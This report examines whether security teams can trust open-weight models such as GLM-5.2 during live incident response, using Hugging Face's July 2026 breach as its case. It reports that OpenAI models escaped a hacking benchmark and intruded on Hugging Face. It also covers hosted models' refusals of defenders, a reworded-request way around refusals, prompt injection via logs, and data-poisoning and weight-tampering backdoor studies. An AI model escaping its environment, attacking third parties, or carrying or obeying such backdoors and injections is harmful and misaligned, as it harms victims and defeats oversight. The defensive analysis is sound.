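# Trusting externally trained model weights during live security incident response

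## Background: incident response, open weights and the Hugging Face case

Incident response is the work of detecting, understanding, containing and recovering from a computer security breach. The defenders who do this work, called responders, have to read a lot of material quickly, including server logs, the commands an intruder typed, fragments of hostile code, and lists of passwords and keys that may have leaked. Large language models can read this material much faster than people can, and security teams have begun to use them for part of it. A team that uses a model trained by someone else relies on the model's findings while the intruder may still be inside, and it cannot determine how the model produced them by inspecting its billions of internal numbers.

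In a well-documented case from July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Hugging Face had first tried American models, but their safeguards hindered the investigation.

### The stages of a response

Detection usually starts with software that sorts through telemetry, the records that machines emit about logins, running programs and network connections, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Responders then do forensic work to figure out what the intruder did, in what order, and which machines and credentials it touched. They also collect indicators of compromise, which are traces that show where an intruder has been, such as a network address or the hash of a file. When they find a trace on one machine,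 they can search for it on all the others. Containment means cutting off the intruder's access, and recovery means returning clean systems to service.

In practice the stages overlap. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had fixed the flaw the intruder had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

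Containment depends heavily on forensic analysis. If the analysis misses a stolen credential, nobody revokes it, and the intruder can use it to get back in after the rebuild. An omission in a forensic summary can therefore do as much harm as a false statement, and it is harder to notice.

### Open-weight and hosted models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Running the model means using those numbers to do arithmetic on an input. The weights contain no list of rules for an auditor to read.

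GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. The model card for *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, a community-built quantised version, lists the original files at about 1.37 terabytes and the quantised ones at about 459 gigabytes. Quantisation stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model needs less memory. NVFP4, an NVIDIA format, uses four bits per weight instead of the original sixteen, and each block of sixteen weights shares a scaling factor that restores the values to roughly their original magnitude. The community version keeps some parts, including the first and last layers, at higher precision. It still needs at least six graphics processors for the weights alone, and eight in practice. Downloading it would take about an hour on a one-gigabit connection, so hardware is likely to be the greater obstacle for a team starting from nothing during an attack.

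GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its trained parameters, but developers of such models usually don't release the training data. Users reach a hosted model through its provider's service, so everything a responder submits leaves the organisation, and the provider can log, filter or refuse it. The provider also knows how the model was trained, and customers can contact the provider when the model goes wrong.

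When responders run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no outside party can observe or block their use of it. They have to rely instead on provenance, the record of who trained, altered, packaged and distributed the weights. That record usually involves several parties. For example, NVIDIA (2026) published a quantised build of GLM-5.2 on 25 June 2026, under the same permissive MIT licence as the original. Anyone who downloads that build relies on Z.ai for the training, on NVIDIA for the conversion, and on Hugging Face to host the files and deliver them intact.

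### Backdoors, prompt injections and ordinary errors

A model might summarise a long log but leave out one address from which the intruder connected. One possible cause is a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into the model and that stays hidden until a particular input or circumstance activates it. This trigger might be a phrase or a date. The resulting behaviour, here omitting the address, is the payload, though security teams also use that word for the code an intruder delivers to a machine. A backdoor is the deliberate form of sleeper behaviour, which is any conduct that passes ordinary tests and changes under later conditions.

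A model with sound weights could make the same omission. An intruder who expects a model to read the logs can plant an instruction in them, for instance in a file name, to leave certain addresses out of any summary. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model obeys the planted text. The model may also have made a mistake, such as losing track of one line among thousands or misreading an unfamiliar encoding.

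The summary looks the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Switching to a model from an unrelated developer will probably remove a backdoor, but a planted sentence will still be in the log and may well work on the new model. An ordinary error often disappears when the responder asks again or splits the log into smaller pieces, but a backdoor whose trigger is in the log will probably activate again.

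The stakes are higher when the model works as an agent and issues tool calls, which are commands or requests that other software executes. A fault in the model can then lead to deleted evidence or to egress, which is network traffic leaving a machine or organisation. The weights cannot do either on their own, because they are only numbers in a file.

### The intrusion of July 2026

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a second, much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, took over a poorly secured server elsewhere on the internet and used it as a base. From there it uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging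 Face's data-processing machines disclose secrets and then run the agent's code. It then used stolen credentials to move into other internal systems.

In a later technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. These dates are compatible with the longer window, which includes preparations outside the company's network. The daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest of the report by the IT firm noze, fit this reading, with 7,677 actions (44 per cent of the total) on Saturday 11 July.

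According to Hugging Face, its own monitoring detected the incident. The monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. The company's disclosure does not name the model.

The team first tried hosted models for the forensic analysis, which required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and remnants of the channel the intruder had used to control compromised machines. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face withheld the models' names on 16 July but identified them on 27 July as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to the timeline quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the models "refused a large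 part of that work". It is unclear from this how much of the analysis they did carry out.

The team then moved the work to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Citing the timeline, noze reports that the build was nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, so Hugging Face ran NVIDIA's conversion rather than the files Z.ai released. Hugging Face said the move also had the benefit of keeping the attacker data, and the credentials in it, inside the company's environment.

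Agents running on the model went through the full log of the intruder's actions and helped the company reconstruct the order of events, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The model also helped decode the intruder's traffic. The intruding agent had compressed its messages, split them up and scrambled them using XOR, an operation that the same key reverses. According to noze, the team found four times as many exposed secrets after reproducing the key as it had with a plain search of the logs.

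Most of the list of exposed secrets therefore depended on decoding done partly by an externally trained model. This result is fairly easy to trust because a wrong key would produce gibberish instead of readable commands. Sorting real damage from decoys has no such built-in check. Much of the evidence also consisted of the agent's own logs, which the team had retrieved from the outside server while stopping the attack. An intruder's logs are an obvious place for a prompt injection, although Hugging Face mentioned none in its disclosure.

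The company estimated that this approach let it do in hours what would usually take days, but it gave no timings in the disclosure and no comparison with people doing the same work by hand. The disclosure appeared three days after the last recorded action, which is consistent with the claim but also with a slower analysis.

### The two counts

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote of "more than 17,000 recorded events" in the attacker's log. On 27 July it reported about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The figures are consistent, though the company doesn't explicitly reconcile them in either summary. The first is most likely a rounded minimum from an investigation still under way, and the second a fuller count from the finished reconstruction. For the later figure, the team took the agent's logs from the outside server, matched them to individual commands, and compared them with records from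 its own platform. The daily counts that noze reproduces add up to 17,613.

The 6,280 clusters are groupings of the same 17,600 actions, with a little under three actions per cluster on average, so adding them to the total would count actions twice. The true total may be higher than 17,600, because that figure covers only the actions the team was able to recover. Hugging Face's July disclosure also referred to "tens of thousands of automated actions", but both counts are too low to support that phrase taken literally.

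### OpenAI's admission

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later provided the answer. According to OpenAI, an alert on 19 July led its security staff to odd behaviour in its own research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that AI agents had stored on a third party's service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server.

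These matches are useful evidence about the quality of the investigation because they come from a second party's records. They confirm a handful of findings, and it is not clear whether GLM-5.2 or a person made those findings.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, after deliberately making them less likely to refuse such work. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the benchmark's solutions. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and the other was an internal research model, which did most of the work. Redwood Research and METR, two groups that study AI risk, later examined the models' behaviour independently.

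### Analysis, not containment

Several news outlets credited GLM-5.2 with a larger role than the disclosure supports. Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 July that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Two days later, the South China Morning Post published Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). On 3 August, TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) and said in the page title that the model had stopped OpenAI's.

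Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis. It attributed detection to its monitoring system, without naming the model there, and said that the company itself had closed the flaw, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI may have added to the confusion by writing in its announcement that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models", which could mean that the models were used for both tasks or only for the reconstruction. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) correctly says that the security team contained the intrusion and that GLM-5.2 had a role in the forensic review.

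The July case offers some evidence about using a model to analyse logs but none about using one to contain an attack, which limits its value as a precedent. A model's log analysis can mislead the people who read it, but they still decide what to do. To contain an attack, a model needs the power to shut down machines and revoke access, so a fault in its weights would directly affect production systems.

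### What "vetted" would have to mean

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model that runs on their own infrastructure "vetted and ready before an incident". Four days later, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on the company's blog, urged every enterprise security team to host an open model in advance. The stated purposes are to avoid being locked out by a provider's safeguards and to keep attacker data and credentials in-house. A model is ready when its files are on disk, the hardware is free, and somebody knows how to start it, but it is much less clear what "vetted" means.

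Trusting a model for incident response would mean, at a minimum, trusting that it can do the job. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders against assuming that their tools will work on real attacker material. A team can test a model beforehand by giving it the logs of an old incident that the team already understands, including live attack code. This would expose refusals and many ordinary errors.

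It would probably not expose a backdoor, which by definition stays inactive until its trigger appears. A team could serve both of Hugging Face's stated purposes, with a model that never refuses and sends no data outside, and still receive a doctored summary. For "vetted" to cover that possibility, the team has to confirm that its files are the ones the developer and the packager released, and then look for hidden behaviour in the weights. Where that search is inconclusive, the team has to rely on restricting what the model can access and checking its findings against the evidence.

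There is no known account of how Hugging Face vetted GLM-5.2. The company described no vetting in the disclosure that contains the advice, and neither Forlini nor noze reports any from the later timeline. The order of events suggests that there was little. The team began with hosted models, and Hugging Face wrote that it "did not anticipate" the limits on its choice. NVIDIA's build had been public for only fourteen days at the time of the first recorded action. The public copy was also on Hugging Face's own platform while the company was under attack, though the company reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models there.

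## Choosing between hosted models, open weights and work by hand

Hugging Face picked its model during an attack, after its first choice had failed. A team that plans ahead has three options: a hosted model with pre-approved access for security work, an open-weight model on its own hardware, or analysis by people using ordinary search and scripting tools. Most teams will want more than one, because the options fail in different ways.

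| | Hosted model, approved access | Open-weight model, own hardware | People and ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Fewer than by default; some remain | Vary by model; the team can switch models | None |
| Confidentiality | Evidence goes to the provider, which often retains it | Evidence stays in-house | Evidence stays in-house |
| Capability | Highest | Some months behind | Slow on large logs |
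| Cost | Charged by use | Graphics processors kept ready | Staff time |
| Dependence | Provider can narrow or withdraw access | Little after the download | None |
| Provenance | Known company, weights closed to inspection | Team can check the files, rarely the training data | No model to trust |

Work by hand is easy to underrate. At one minute per action, the 17,600 actions in the July log would take about 290 hours to read, or a working week for seven people. Reading only the 6,280 clusters would take about 105 hours, and scripts would shorten that further. This is too slow to keep up with a fast intruder, but many breaches leave far less evidence, and a team facing a small one may not need a model at all.

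### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of refusals. It analysed 2,390 single-turn requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A response counted as a refusal if the model declined outright, deflected the request, or gave only generic advice.

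By this count the models refused 12.2 per cent of requests. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The rate varied much more by task: 43.8 per cent for system hardening, 34.3 per cent for malware analysis, 22.7 per cent for vulnerability assessment and 18.9 per cent for incident response. Log analysis drew no refusals, but this is probably not good evidence that the models will help with forensic work, because the researchers put each request in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last on the list. A request to read a log that mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach would have gone into another category.

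Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that stated the work was authorised, against 11.6 per cent of those that did not. They refused 50 per cent of requests with both. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authority marks a request as sensitive, or resembles the false claims people use to bypass models' safeguards.

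Another possibility is that students mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something risky. To test this, the researchers removed the authorisation wording without changing the task, and refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. However, they describe rewriting only the refused prompts, so the rate could not have risen, and they don't report resending the original prompts as a control.

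Avoiding certain words may not help much either. The researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the suspicious words and authorisation phrases scored 0.572. Refusals seem to have depended more on the subject of a request than on individual words, and a responder who needs help with an intrusion can't change the subject.

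These figures are a poor guide to how current models behave. All three models date from 2024, and the automatic detector counted too many refusals. In a sample of 200 responses, it flagged 50 per cent as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35 per cent. Some requests were also less clearly defensive than the study suggests. One example in the appendix is a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network.

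More recent evidence is anecdotal but consistent with this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. In TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), the security company ExtraHop described a lab exercise in which its staff asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a flaw in Windows software. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the task once the staff described it as odd network behaviour and broke it into steps, but one major model refused every version.

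A team could rehearse on an old incident to measure how often a model refuses the team's requests, and should repeat the rehearsal after each model update.

### Trusted-access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer verified defenders versions of their models with looser safeguards. OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) listed malware analysis and the reverse engineering of compiled programs among the tasks the company would unblock. So a less restricted American model was available two months before the Hugging Face breach, but only to teams that had already been vetted.

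In August the company reorganised the scheme into two levels, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, covers incident response and malware analysis. It removes GPT-5.6 Sol's system-level safeguards, the separate filters that screen requests before the model answers. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, for work such as testing exploits. Individuals and organisations can apply, subject to identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration about use. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months and, on its *Daybreak* page, invites state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register.

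Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organisations on paid plans and explicitly includes incident response. The higher tiers are for organisations that do authorised attack testing. Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting long-lived keys.

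These programmes probably remove many of the refusals a responder would otherwise meet, though neither company has published a refusal rate for forensic requests. OpenAI published a test on advanced offensive requests, such as bypassing authentication and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Blue access therefore hardly changes what the model itself will refuse. That may not matter when a responder is reading an intruder's commands, but it could when they need to reproduce an exploit to learn which machines it worked on.

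Timing is a harder problem. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and on most business products an administrator must then switch it on. The intruder was in Hugging Face's production systems for about three days, so an application made on the first day might have succeeded near the end of the intrusion. A refused applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals for its verification, according to its troubleshooting guide. In the same guide, OpenAI apologizes for a technical error that led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts, and warns approved users that they may still meet refusals or have requests rerouted to a fallback model.

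Anthropic's approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a company that investigates breaches for clients needs a separate approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week. OpenAI covers such firms through a partner programme for security vendors, which it expanded in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

Trusted access doesn't improve confidentiality much. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone enrolled, except organisations that already hold an exemption. OpenAI treats retention as a separate setting, which a team should raise before it uses the model. Trusted access therefore solves only part of the problem for a team that can't send customers' data or working passwords outside. OpenAI's models are also available inside Amazon's cloud, according to *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). This may suit a company that already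 keeps its logs there, but the provider still controls the model.

### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the model that Hugging Face used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a day before the intruder's first recorded action. But it includes a share valuation from 17 July, so this version came out after Hugging Face had relied on the model.

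CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. These are its main scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
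| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

On three mathematics tests GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 per cent, level with the American models.

To compare models across tests, CAISI used a method from school exam marking that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It models the probability of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number to a probability, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. By this measure, GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

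ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. A responder rarely needs to build one. None of CAISI's tests involved reconstructing an intrusion from logs, so the gap between 21.4 and 40.7 is little evidence of how much worse GLM-5.2 would be at forensic work. CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests, so an ordinary customer sending the same requests could get much less out of those models.

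To test for refusals, CAISI restored the safeguards and ran ten ExploitBench tasks, counting how many messages each model exchanged before it stopped cooperating, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, but it refused most of a separate set of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. A responder who pastes in an intruder's instructions might trigger similar refusals, though the team could then switch to another model or retrain the model not to refuse.

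The agent-hijacking tests are more relevant because they measure prompt injection. CAISI ran each model as an office assistant and hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 published attacks, chose the best for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, and measured how often that attack worked on fresh cases. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, for a single task and hiding place. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the American closed models. An intruder who knows which model the defenders run can tailor attacks in the same way, and can test them on an identical copy if the model is open-weight.

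CAISI lists evaluations of general capability, hacking capability, hijacking and safeguards, but no search for backdoors. A hijacking test can't replace that search, since a backdoor may respond to a harmless-looking phrase that only its maker knows. CAISI also tested an 8-bit version of the weights, whereas Hugging Face ran NVIDIA's 4-bit conversion. A team can cite the assessment as evidence that GLM-5.2 is capable and fairly resistant to prompt injection, but not as evidence about whether Z.ai or anyone else hid something in it.

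### Open-weight models in late 2026

Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, it tied with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, for the highest score among open-weight models on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both scored 60, while the leading hosted model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the gap may now be wider.

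GLM-5.3 is clearly ahead of Kimi K3 for security work. Z.ai measured it at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 is close to CAISI's 21.4, which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 easier to believe. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety testing but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

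GLM-5.3 has the same size and architecture as GLM-5.2, so a four-bit version should also need eight graphics processors in practice. At eight bits, the format on the *GLM-5.3* model page, the weights take roughly 750 gigabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of graphics memory, which is enough for the weights and a working margin. The model uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, which makes it faster, but all of them must still be in memory. Z.ai also offers *GLM-5.3-Flash*, with 320 billion parameters, which would need less than half the space.

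A team without such hardware could use Z.ai's own online service, which costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, but it would be sending its evidence to Z.ai, a Chinese provider. Renting a server and installing the weights there avoids this, though the team would still have to trust the cloud company.

### The dispute over Chinese-trained weights

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published the main argument for defenders having a model that no provider can switch off. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face. He proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that the security team has the final say over what its AI may do. This differs from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is kept and how it is treated. A team can achieve operational sovereignty by keeping a fallback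 for when its main model refuses, or by using a model that doesn't refuse at all.

Hugging Face's advice to keep a vetted model ready in-house rests on a similar view. The advice comes from experience, but the company also makes its money distributing open models.

Bianco argues most convincingly for the need for a fallback. He goes too far in calling GLM-5.2 unconstrained, since it refused some malicious requests in CAISI's tests. He also concedes that building and running frontier-class models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams. Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting them is its business. A smaller team may get most of the same benefit at lower cost from approved access with two unrelated providers, if it can send them the evidence.

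Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two committees of the US House of Representatives, make the opposing case. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to remove than network equipment because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without recording their origin. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their twelve recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an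 "AI bill of materials" to record which models a product contains.

They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which had put Chinese models into everyday products. The argument about dependence is much weaker for a fallback that a team starts on an isolated server, uses for a week and deletes. The warning about hidden behaviour still applies in full, because one doctored summary could leave an intruder inside the network.

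Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but opposes a general ban. He argues that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. This is a fair point about a company caught unprepared, but a weaker argument about policy, because OpenAI already had a programme for vetted defenders and a team told in advance that it could not use GLM-5.2 would have had reason to join.

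### Legal and contractual limits

In July Sherman wrote that there were few restrictions on using Chinese models inside the United States. The chairmen's proposed bar is a recommendation, and a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was still before Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but downloading published weights sends nothing to the developer. A responder who would have to share material with Z.ai to get technical support should ask a lawyer first.

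Licences and contracts are more likely to cause trouble. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash use the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own, and the House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Customer contracts may forbid sending data to an AI provider or restrict which software may process it. Government bodies and their contractors often have stricter rules. A team should settle this when it chooses the model, since its lawyers will be busy during a breach.

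### National origin as evidence about a backdoor

A model's country of origin is some evidence about motive, because a government that can compel a developer's cooperation might use that power. The House chairmen argue that Chinese developers answer to Beijing. In an April letter to Airbnb, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they also cited a finding that state-backed models covertly censor and manipulate information to comply with Chinese law. If that finding is correct, political demands influence the weights. But anyone can detect censorship by asking about the forbidden subject, and training it in openly doesn't show that a developer would sabotage a forensic report.

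A model's country of origin is much weaker evidence of whether a particular file contains a backdoor. A developer's employee could add one, as could someone converting the weights, or an attacker could plant poisoned text on the web for a developer in any country to collect. American hosted models are no easier for a customer to examine, but an American customer has legal recourse against the provider in its own courts.

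People in this debate usually give too little weight to who the intruder is likely to be. A backdoor arranged by the Chinese state would be most dangerous in an investigation of Chinese state hackers, because the state would have a reason to hide what they did. It would have served little purpose in July, when the intruder was an American company's runaway agent. But responders seldom know who the intruder is on the first day, and Hugging Face did not. A team that expects Chinese state intrusions has good reason to prefer a different model, or at least to have a second one from an unrelated developer.

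Publishing the training data would provide more direct evidence. A few developers do this, including the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus. Outsiders can search their data for suspicious pairings of a trigger and a response. They can't do this for GLM-5.3 because Z.ai has not disclosed its training data. A search could still miss a backdoor, since the data runs to trillions of words and a careful attacker would avoid obvious patterns. Only an expensive retraining could confirm that the published data produced the published weights. The versions of OLMo and Apertus released in 2025 had at most 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, respectively. They are easier to run than GLM-5.3 but would probably handle much less of a complicated investigation.

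## What compromised weights could do to an investigation

A backdoor can damage an investigation only if someone has planted it, something in the investigation activates it, and the responders miss the result. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the first two are possible, but nobody has publicly documented the whole sequence in a real investigation.

### Who could plant a backdoor

The original developer has the best opportunity to add a backdoor, because it controls the training data, the training process and the evaluations it publishes. But as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, anyone who later edits the weights, quantises them or fine-tunes them (trains them further on a smaller set of examples) could add one. An outsider could also do so by contaminating the training data.

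Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an outsider would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, to compromise a model. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, or how improbable the text was. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

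The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean examples also hardly changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

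This is good evidence that a huge training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison, but weaker evidence that a stranger could sabotage a forensic model. The backdoor only produced gibberish, which any responder would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. GLM-5.2 also has nearly sixty times as many parameters as their largest model.

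French researchers have since planted triggers under more realistic conditions. *Gaperon* (2025), by Godey and colleagues, describes a family of models trained on two to four trillion tokens, compared with at most 260 billion in the earlier experiments. The team planted two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other from English to German. The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and the model saw each sample only once.

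The team tested the triggers on 1,000 fresh documents. The eight-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, switched to French 98.9 per cent of the time and to German 98.3 per cent. The rates were 91.2 and 89.6 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 99.3 and 99.0 per cent for the 24-billion-parameter model. The result shows that a backdoor can survive trillions of tokens of other text. It does not confirm that 250 poisoned samples would be enough at this scale, because the team used about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues. Godey and colleagues announced the poisoning and released the models openly so that others could study how to find such triggers.

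An attacker who alters finished weights needs much less. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes using a small add-on called a LoRA adapter to fine-tune a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The models put malicious code into particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally. One such attack cost under $100, according to a French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers did it by editing only a few neurons.

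A backdoor added by a model's developer could reach every user of the model, while an altered copy affects only the people who download it. But for most teams, an altered copy from an unfamiliar uploader is probably the more likely danger, because so many people could make one. Teams can also avoid it more easily, by checking where the files came from.

### Evidence that carries a trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare phrase. Matsuoka lists many others, including a combination of ordinary technical terms, a date, a political or organisational context, text that a tool returns, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. The hardware can also be a trigger. In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), the same weights stayed dormant on an NVIDIA processor and ran a system command on an Apple one.

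An attacker usually has to find a way to get the trigger to the model, but an intruder under investigation already has one. The intruder chooses many of the commands, file names and account names that end up in the logs, and often writes the malware that responders ask the model to explain. Responders can't simply remove unfamiliar strings first, because those strings may be evidence.

Prompt injection reaches a model by the same path, but a trigger is harder to spot. A person or a filter may recognise an injected instruction because it has to state what the attacker wants. With a trigger, the payload is already in the weights, so the trigger can look like any other file name. If the intruder has encoded the trigger, a filter may miss it until responders decode the traffic and give the model the plain text.

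The closest experiment is BadAgent, which Matsuoka summarises. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to work as agents, and hid some of the triggers in the material the agents handled instead of in the user's request. One such trigger made an agent click a malicious element on a web page. The attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and the agents did nothing covert on clean inputs. But the researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments, so an attacker would need a lot of control over the training to reproduce the result.

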